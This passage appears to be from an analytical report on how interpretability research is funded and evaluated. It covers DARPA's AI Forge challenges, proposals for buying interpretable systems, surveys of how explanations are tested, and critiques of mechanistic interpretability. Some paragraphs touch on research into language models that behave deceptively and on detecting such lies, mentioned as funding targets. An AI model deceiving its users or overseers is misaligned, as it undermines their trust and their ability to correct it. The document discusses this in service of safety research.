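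The third challenge deals with a weakness of the 2016 programme, which had no direct check that explanations were true. DARPA now warns that automated systems could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that make people trust a model too much. It wants continuous verification so that helpful-sounding explanations don't introduce new errors.

The fifth challenge is barely interpretability research, because checking whether an AI system's chemistry is right doesn't require finding out how the system arrived at it. Counting AI Forge's interpretability projects by the June headings would therefore give too high a number.

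DARPA promised to revise the report every six months, and the second list is quite different. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges under four headings. Only two remain under interpretability, "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability". The challenge on scientific results has moved to a new heading, AI Assurance, where it fits better. Agents now appear under the control heading. Automated explanations for different kinds of user no longer appear in the headings, though applicants might still produce some within another project.

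Within six months, interpretability fell from a third of the challenges to less than a quarter. This change shows more about purpose than about funding, because nobody has published how the awards will be divided. In 2016 DARPA wanted end users to understand, trust and manage AI systems. The question now is whether anyone can detect a failure early enough to act, and then establish its cause and how to correct it. This is much closer to safety-relevant work, provided the teams test their methods on real failures.

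### Do companies neglect these questions?

DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that industry underfunds these challenges because they lack an "immediate commercial payoff". It drew up the list of challenges after a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. The report doesn't name the companies.

The argument is only partly convincing for interpretability. Company laboratories paid for most of the early mechanistic research, long before a federal programme asked for it. Companies that sell AI agents also have a commercial reason to find out why an agent went wrong after 200 steps, since customers will want an explanation if it deletes their database. The argument is stronger for problems that few customers have, such as explaining a decision based on several sensor streams to an officer with seconds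 to act, or meeting military certification rules.

DARPA's wording is also cautious. It says these problems are not industry's "primary focus", but the same is true of nearly all work other than building and selling better models. DARPA expects the research to help industry, as well as federal agencies, adopt AI faster. If DARPA is right, companies would benefit from the research, even if none of them wants to pay for all of it.

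On its programme page, DARPA promises companies more credibility in national security, a chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems, and help from the best university researchers. If AI Forge produces the tests that agencies later use to decide which models to buy, the sellers will have helped design the tests for their own products. They know their models better than anyone else, so tests designed without them might be worse. But an academic who thinks the companies asked the wrong question has no obvious place to propose a different one, since each proposal has to address a published challenge.

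In its request, DARPA asked each university to describe its expertise, name key researchers and rank the three fields by interest, and warned that company representatives who join the forum may see the answers. Companies could use them to recruit researchers. The results will probably be open too, as DARPA wants permissive licences that let anyone reuse the software. That would help other academics and let companies put the work into products without paying for it.

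In return, universities are supposed to get access to frontier-scale computing and models. The first round offers this through the cloud, and applicants estimate how many "model credits" they need. GovSignals doesn't specify whether applicants can read and change a commercial model's internals or only send it queries. Queries are enough for the long-horizon challenge, but a team working on causal mechanisms needs access to the internals. Without it, the team would have to use an open model such as Llama, which it could already study through NDIF.

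The military also has influence, since eleven of the thirteen government sponsors on the website are defence or intelligence bodies. The other two are the NSF and CAISI. Military users have usefully high demands. An operator who has to decide whether to stop a system can't do much with an attractive visualisation, so it is natural to test whether an explanation improves that decision. But AI Forge, like the 2016 programme, has little to offer someone in Ann's position, who is affected by a system's decisions but doesn't operate it.

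### What can a team do in twelve months?

A year is enough for some useful interpretability research. A group with working software could run intervention tests on an open model, build a benchmark, or check whether a probe still works when an agent's task lasts hours. It could also get a clear negative result, as Google DeepMind's team did with sparse autoencoders. Short projects also suit the field because a model may be obsolete within a year.

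A year isn't long enough to train a doctoral student, and it leaves little time to hire anyone. DARPA is in such a hurry that it asked universities whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days. The money will therefore tend to go to groups that already have the people, the tools and a legal department that can handle contracts quickly. These groups will mostly do what they were already doing, but faster. Judging by Myers and Tham's experiment, a longer grant might not have made most of them much bolder.

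DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the launch announcement, promises "high-risk, high-reward research", which is hard to reconcile with a demonstration to a governing council after twelve months. The two hardest parts of the causal challenge are predicting how mechanisms behave under stress and following how their logic shifts during operation. A team could demonstrate either on a small example within a year. Testing whether the method works on a system that people have used for months would require a second grant, which AI Forge doesn't guarantee.

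The list of challenges changes between rounds, which adds to the difficulty. A team that lost in the first round can submit a revised idea later, but only if it fits the later round's challenges. Anyone who spent the summer planning an automated explanation system for the June list must now present it as something else. DARPA's contractors in 2017, by contrast, had four years and fairly stable goals.

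### Paying for interpretability by buying it

In its 2025 memo on accelerating interpretability, the Federation of American Scientists proposed government support that went beyond grants. The author, a policy fellow, argues that time is short because companies expect to need five to ten years to understand their models reliably, while some experts expect AI with human-level general abilities as early as 2027. If such AI arrives first, a government would have to choose between using powerful systems that nobody understands and falling behind.

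The memo first proposes making interpretability a "strategic priority" in the National AI R&D Strategic Plan. The White House budget office could then tell agencies to follow the plan, and Congress could fund requests from DARPA and the NSF. The memo also suggests tax credits for companies that do interpretability research and customers who adopt interpretable systems. Wikiwand's *AI Action Plan* reports that the administration's plan later called for making interpretability, control and robustness priorities in the forthcoming strategic plan, matching the memo's first proposal.

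The second proposal would have agencies sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability organisations. They would attack AI systems meant for high-stakes use, then study the internals to fix any weaknesses they find. AI Forge brings together the agencies the memo names, but it pays universities to work on general challenges rather than to repair a particular system.

The purchasing proposal could have the largest effect, because it would give companies a reason to spend their own money on interpretability. When comparing bids for a high-stakes system, an agency would add to the cost of a system whose workings nobody understands. Suppose two systems perform equally well, but the opaque one costs $10 million and the interpretable one $11 million. The agency thinks the opaque system has a 10% chance of a failure costing $15 million, so it adds $1.5 million to that bid. It adds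 only $0.3 million to the other bid, because it thinks engineers could spot the problem earlier in the interpretable system, reducing the chance of failure to 2%. The interpretable system then wins, at $11.3 million against $11.5 million.

The comparison depends on the 2% figure. If the true figure is 5%, the interpretable system costs $11.75 million and the agency should have bought the other one. Nobody can yet measure how much an explanation method lowers the chance of a failure, and the memo calls ranking systems by interpretability "currently challenging". It suggests that NIST could start developing standard measures, but says this may be premature. Without such measures, an agency that applied the preference would have to rely on suppliers' own demonstrations, and a supplier can add a dashboard to any system without making it more interpretable.

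## Do funders favour pictures over work that makes AI safer?

A supplier who wants a government contract can add a dashboard to an opaque system, and critics suspect that researchers who want a grant do something similar. Spelled out, the charge is an argument in four steps:

1. Pictures of neural networks are easier to show to sponsors than other results.
2. Funders' calls and deliverables reward what grantees can show.
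3. Pictures say little about whether an AI system is safe.
4. Tested safety work therefore gets less money than it otherwise would.

Most critics of the field have argued only that pictures say little about safety. The claims about money need separate evidence.

### Are pictures easier to sell?

Funders plausibly do favour pictures, because a sponsor can take in a heat map in seconds, while an intervention test takes several minutes to explain. Funders use pictures too. DARPA introduced its 2016 programme with a slide of an imagined future system that justified the label "cat" by listing fur, whiskers and claws, and then showing a picture of a feature.

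In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) explain why pictures might sway people. They write that a striking graphic can produce "a strong feeling of comprehension" whether or not it is faithful to the model, and they advise being more sceptical the more intuitive a picture feels. But they were warning researchers about fooling themselves, and they cite no experiment on people who award grants. The claim that pictures sway funders therefore rests mostly on common sense.

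The best objection is that a tested result can be just as easy to show as a picture. Golden Gate Claude was an intervention test that anyone could enjoy, and so was the removal of trees from an image of a church. If sponsors like vivid results, researchers have a reason to make their tests vivid, but not necessarily to skip them.

### What six funders asked for

The claim that funders reward what grantees can show is easier to check, because the calls for proposals and project plans are public. The table distinguishes what grantees must deliver from what counts as success.

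| Call or grant | What needs explaining | For whom | What grantees deliver | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, 2016 | Decisions by systems that classify events or control simulated vehicles | Analysts and operators | A prototype with a user interface, software, slides and reports | Users do their task better, and the model stays accurate |
| South Korea's Plug and Play platform, 2022–2026 | Decisions by AI systems whose developers had not planned for explanations | Users of those systems | Software that adds explanations | Papers, patents and software, in the centre's own reports |
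| Giannotti's European grant, from 2019 | Automated decisions, and whole models | People affected by decisions, and professionals such as doctors | Methods, a benchmarking platform, a legal and ethical framework, and case studies | Benchmarks and users' assessments, as planned by the team |
| China's science foundation, 2026 | Hardly any existing model; mostly scientific problems | Scientists, doctors and engineers | New models, theory and prototypes | Targets for size, data and use, but none for the quality of explanations |
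| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Deceptive behaviour by language models | People who use or monitor the models | Methods or evaluations, with interim and final reports | Beating methods that don't use the model's weights |
| AI Forge, June 2026 | Decisions and failures of models and AI agents | Military and intelligence staff | Openly licensed results and a demonstration after a year | Testable causal claims, and benchmarks based on missions |

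None of the six requires a picture, but several reward work that presents well. DARPA scheduled the first demonstrations of its 2016 programme for months 6 and 12, and the first formal evaluation for months 14 to 16. It also wanted links to "video demos" for the programme's website. In AI Forge, selected teams present their ideas at a Pitch Day before a governing council chooses the winners, according to GovSignals. One of the challenges includes a request for techniques that "visualize" an AI agent's planning (DARPA).

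But the funders that asked for the most demonstrations also asked for tests. For its 2016 programme, DARPA planned automated checks that developers could run at any time, perhaps monthly tests with paid online workers, and yearly experiments with people doing harder tasks. It preferred video problems whose explanations were "not obvious in the video alone", which makes a heat map over the video less likely to be enough. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation that wants lie detectors, holds meetings with its grantees but promises that these are "not evaluative", so a good presentation shouldn't matter much once a team has its money.

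The grant to Fosca Giannotti in Italy is even weaker evidence that funders favour pictures over work that makes AI safer. The project's main methods produce rules and counterfactuals rather than pictures, and according to the plan on CORDIS, users were to assess the explanations.

DARPA, South Korea, China and AI Forge all favour working systems that can be demonstrated. This bias towards building can hurt careful study of a mechanism as much as a bias towards pictures would. A team that spends three years finding out how a model stores a customer's age may have no usable tool at the end.

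The table doesn't show how reviewers scored proposals or what the winners would have done without the money. Funders can also change their plans, as DARPA did when it dropped its common test problems. The six entries are prominent examples rather than a random sample, and they leave out research by companies' own salaried employees. Google and OpenAI employees made many of the best-known pictures without responding to a call for proposals.

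### How do researchers test their explanations?

If researchers mostly publish attractive examples, their papers should contain few other kinds of evidence. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) checked this in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, using papers from 2014 to 2020 at twelve leading computer science conferences. They found 606 papers whose titles had words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". After removing workshop papers and irrelevant ones, they read 361, of which 312 introduced a new explanation method.

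Of those 312 papers, 33% relied only on examples, such as a few heat maps that looked sensible. In 58% the researchers measured some property of the explanations, and in 22% they tested them on people. Only 23% of the tests on people used experts in the subject (about 16 papers, or 5% of the total).

The share of papers relying only on examples fell over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. This is better than the charge suggests, but a numerical score isn't always evidence that an explanation is true. Coherence, meaning agreement with what people already believe, was one of the two properties researchers measured most often. A heat map for "dog" scores well on coherence if it highlights the dog, even if the network was responding to the lawn. Researchers less often measured correctness, meaning agreement with what the model does.

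Nauta and colleagues found that the most common kind of explanation was importance scores, which they counted separately from heat maps, so pictures did not dominate.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched the publication database Scopus and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which only 253 mentioned some kind of test on people in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of these 253 papers. They discarded 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the remaining 237 reported a test on people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

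The true share is probably much higher. The search counted only abstracts with a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" wasn't on the list, so an abstract that mentioned only a "user study with 60 participants" would not have counted. If the 22% that Nauta and colleagues found applied to all 18,254 papers, about 4,000 of them, rather than 128, would have tested their explanations on people. The conferences in their survey are unusually selective, so the real figure may be well below that. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their search had missed nine papers out of ten, the share would be only 7%.

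The finding about papers that did mention tests on people is more reliable, and it still shows poor testing. Of these 237 papers, 109 did not include such a test. Of the 128 that did, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some used only two or three experts. Many of the tests consisted of little more than a yes-or-no question about whether the participant found the method explainable. DARPA's planned experiments, which checked whether people did a job better, were much more demanding.

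Neither survey relates these results to funding. Nauta and colleagues classified papers by data, explanation, problem, model, task and method, but not by funder. They also excluded safety and fairness as separate subjects and didn't count research that uses explanations to look for bias in a model, so their figures can't show whether safety-relevant work is rare. Suh and colleagues did their research at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with money from the US Defense Department, so at least one military funder has paid for criticism of untested explanations.

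### How much can a picture tell you about safety?

Leavitt and Morcos make the most careful case against relying on pictures. They did the work at Facebook AI Research, so this criticism, like the Google team's tests of saliency maps, came from inside a company. Their main complaint is that researchers make claims no result could contradict. They show how to improve such a claim, using the idea that single neurons which respond to one kind of thing are important to a network:

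- Very weak: these selective neurons are "the foundation" of how the network works. Nobody can test this, because "foundation" could mean almost anything.
- Weak: if selectivity is important, the network should contain selective neurons. This could turn out false, but finding such neurons doesn't show that the network needs them.
- Average: switching off selective neurons should make the network less accurate.
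- Strong: switching off neurons that respond to curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, and reduce it more the more selective the neurons are. If the network instead stores curves as a pattern across many neurons, removing that pattern should do more damage.

A feature visualization on its own supports only the weak claim, and it can mislead even there. Leavitt and Morcos describe a neuron that responds most strongly to random static, yet its "ideal" image might be a plain grey square.

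They also had evidence that the selective neurons people like to visualize can be unimportant. In earlier work they had trained networks with a penalty for containing neurons that respond mainly to one class of image. Most did as well as networks trained without the penalty, and some did better. This is stronger evidence than they could get by switching neurons off after training, because a network trained without selective neurons can learn another solution.

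Heat maps have also done poorly in tests with people. Leavitt and Morcos cite one study in which heat maps did not help people predict a network's answers to questions about images, and another in which they helped only slightly. A map that doesn't help people predict what a model will do with an ordinary photograph is unlikely to help them foresee a rare and dangerous failure.

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook also argue that most explainable AI explains a system piece by piece and doesn't reveal how it works as a whole, which people need to know to judge its safety. They propose mechanistic interpretability instead, with methods borrowed from the life sciences.

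The best reply is that pictures are a good place to start. OpenAI's circuits research grew out of feature visualization, and the baseball test on the whale photograph also began with a picture. On this view, if a funder had refused to pay for pictures in 2017, the later tests might not have happened.

This defence is reasonable only if the later work is sound. Leavitt and Morcos list OpenAI's first circuits paper among works whose claims rest on visualization or other qualitative evidence, so they would not have accepted it as a success. The history also doesn't show that researchers needed the pictures, since they might have found the same circuits by starting with the weights. But Leavitt and Morcos don't object to pictures as a source of ideas, and they praise GAN Dissection, the MIT work on generated churches, because its pictures record the effects of an intervention.

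Later mechanistic research does better by their standard. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that hypotheses in causal and mechanistic work tend to be weakly to moderately falsifiable. A good hypothesis would need a stable internal part to act on, an effect that researchers can predict, and a clear rule for what counts as failure. In the study of names in mortgage decisions, the results varied so much between models that researchers would have struggled to predict the result for another model.

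### Chosen examples and toy problems

*EIS XIII*, a 2024 review by Stephen Casper of MIT, accused Anthropic of offering "cherry-picked proofs of concept". This criticism applies to numbers and interventions as well as pictures. If an autoencoder produces 1,000 features and people label only 30% of them correctly, its makers still have 300 good examples to choose from when deciding what to publish. A reader who saw ten of those examples could not tell that most of the labels were wrong.

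Casper also criticizes researchers for picking problems because they are easy. A small model or an artificial task is useful when the right answer is known, since a method that fails there will probably fail elsewhere. But success there is only weak evidence that a method will work on the large models people use. Casper therefore wants researchers to compare their tools with other methods, as Google DeepMind's team later did when it found that its autoencoders performed worse.

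Despite his complaint, Casper remains part of the field, and he wants better tests of interpretability rather than an end to it. He co-wrote the research agenda *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities.

### The case against the whole mechanistic programme

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), doubt that anyone can explain a large model through its neurons and circuits, however good the tests are. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. They argue that AI models are similarly complex systems, so researchers should study patterns at a higher level.

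Their strongest argument is that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out some of what a leading model does. The model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can hold about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could describe what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. What the explanation leaves out will mostly be unusual cases, where many of the dangers are.

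This is a good argument against the goal of understanding an entire network, which Olah set out in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. It is weaker against explanations of one behaviour. A mechanic can find out why a car won't start without describing the whole car. But the omitted cases matter for safety, because knowing how a model told one lie doesn't rule out other ways it could lie.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the record, and two of their examples are especially useful:

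- In 2021, researchers collected the sentences that most excited a single neuron in BERT, an early language model, and saw a convincing pattern. When they used a different collection of text, the pattern disappeared.
- In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. They found a group of parts that seemed to be involved, but these did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

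The list is weaker evidence against the programme than it looks. It includes saliency maps, although Olah coined the word "mechanistic" to distance his work from them, and it omits the saliency methods that passed Google's tests. The BERT result is mainly a reason to check findings on a second dataset. The Chinchilla result is stronger evidence against the programme, because researchers put a great deal of effort into studying a large model.

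Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which identifies patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or weakens them. Hendrycks helped to develop the method, so the recommendation isn't neutral. The method still counts as interpretability in the sense used here, because it involves looking inside the model. A team could use it to apply for Schmidt Sciences' money if the method beat the foundation's baselines.

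Hendrycks and Hiscott are the only ones among these critics who blame funders, and they do so in one sentence. They write that the attention given to mechanistic work should depend on results and not mainly on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". They don't examine any grants, but Olah's role in the 2021 call gives the remark some support. However, they think funders have been too fond of reverse engineering, which is a different complaint from favouring pictures. Many supporters of reverse engineering took it up as a better alternative to pictures. Open Philanthropy had also already moved towards useful results by the time Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote.

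### Does tested safety work get less money?

The answer depends on what interpretability competes with for funding. The US National Science Foundation seems to have spent more on robustness, including safety, than on interpretability, and DARPA budgeted nearly as much for mathematical guarantees as for explanations. South Korea did favour explainability, but it also funded work on circuits. China's programme dropped safety from its research directions without replacing it with pictures.

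Foundations now lean towards safety. Schmidt Sciences offers up to $1 million for an interpretability project on deception. Its separate programme on trustworthy AI offers grants of up to $5 million for research on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from leading models, so a safety researcher who doesn't use interpretability can apply for more from the same foundation.

Within interpretability, the charge that funders favour pictures over safety work fits the years before 2021 better than the years since. DARPA's explainable AI programme focused little on models that might behave badly, and most of the well-known image work concerned harmless objects. But none of the critics has produced a record of sponsors turning down tested safety proposals in favour of visual ones, which would be evidence that pictures took money from safety tests. Few people may have been proposing tests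 for deception when the best available networks could only label photographs.

### Four explanations that don't involve sponsors' taste

Image networks were cheap to study, and a picture is the natural way to explain a photograph. Researchers who study loan applications usually produce lists or rules instead. South Korea's programme produced heat maps for hospital scans and ranked features for bank data, which suggests that the kind of data affects the form of an explanation a good deal, even under the same funder.

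Publication habits could have a similar effect. A good figure helps a paper get noticed, and a user study takes months that a conference deadline may not allow. At the twelve conferences that Nauta and colleagues surveyed, the share of papers relying only on examples fell over time, possibly because reviewers became stricter. Suh and colleagues wonder whether researchers who test explanations on people tend to publish at human-computer interaction conferences, but have not yet checked.

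Users and regulators also need explanations that non-experts can read. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) told applicants that the user would know the subject but would not be an expert in AI. A doctor might need a marked region on a scan, while Ann, the refused loan applicant, might need a short list of reasons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites the legal requirement to explain some decisions as one reason for interpretability research. Funders who pay for readable explanations may simply be responding to that need, though this doesn't excuse explanations that are false.

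Poor access to the leading commercial models helps explain why academics run so few intervention tests on them, but not why they make so many heat maps. A gradient heat map requires access to a model's internals, so a researcher who can only send queries can't make one, but can still produce lists of scores or suggestions such as "reduce your debt". To improve access, Schmidt Sciences and AI Forge offer credits for commercial models, but these usually buy only queries.

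### How could anyone find out?

An easy first step would be to add funders to the list of 312 papers that Nauta and colleagues have published, but the list is probably too small for a reliable comparison. Gnewuch and colleagues found that companies paid for 10% of AI papers in general, and public bodies and charities for 51%. If the same shares applied to this list, there would be about 31 papers in one group and 159 in the other. Overall, 33% of the listed papers rely only on examples, and comparing groups of these sizes would reliably detect only a gap of around 26 percentage points or more. To detect a fall from 33% to 23%, a study would need about 315 papers in each group, and more if several came from the same laboratory.

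Size alone would not separate a funder's influence from its choice of researchers. A better study would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly lost:

1. Several funders would share the scores of all their applicants in confidence.
2. The study team would pick applicants just above and just below each cut-off, who should be similar apart from the money.
3. Readers who didn't know who had won would classify each applicant's papers from before and after the decision. They would record whether the main evidence was a picture, whether any test could have failed, and whether the work concerned harmful behaviour.
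4. They would also record the kind of data, the conference, the intended user and the level of model access.
5. The team would check whether the winners' work changed more than the losers' did.

If researchers favour pictures because image models take little compute, rather than because funders prefer them, grant winners and unsuccessful applicants who study the same kind of data should use pictures equally often. If publication habits are the cause, the same team on the same grant should rely on pictures more at some conferences than at others. If users' needs are the cause, explanations for doctors should look alike whoever paid for them. If limited access to large models is the cause, researchers should run more intervention tests once a service such as NDIF lets them examine a large model, even if their funder stays the same.

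This would measure the effect of winning money but miss part of the effect of a call's wording, because the losing applicants had also planned their research around the call. A funder could measure the wording's effect by randomly assigning half its winners to finish with a demonstration and the other half with a test whose pass mark they had agreed in advance. AI Forge would be convenient for this, since its projects last a year and GovSignals expects a new round about every six months. But it plans only several awards a year, so it would have to pool its results with those of other funders to learn much.
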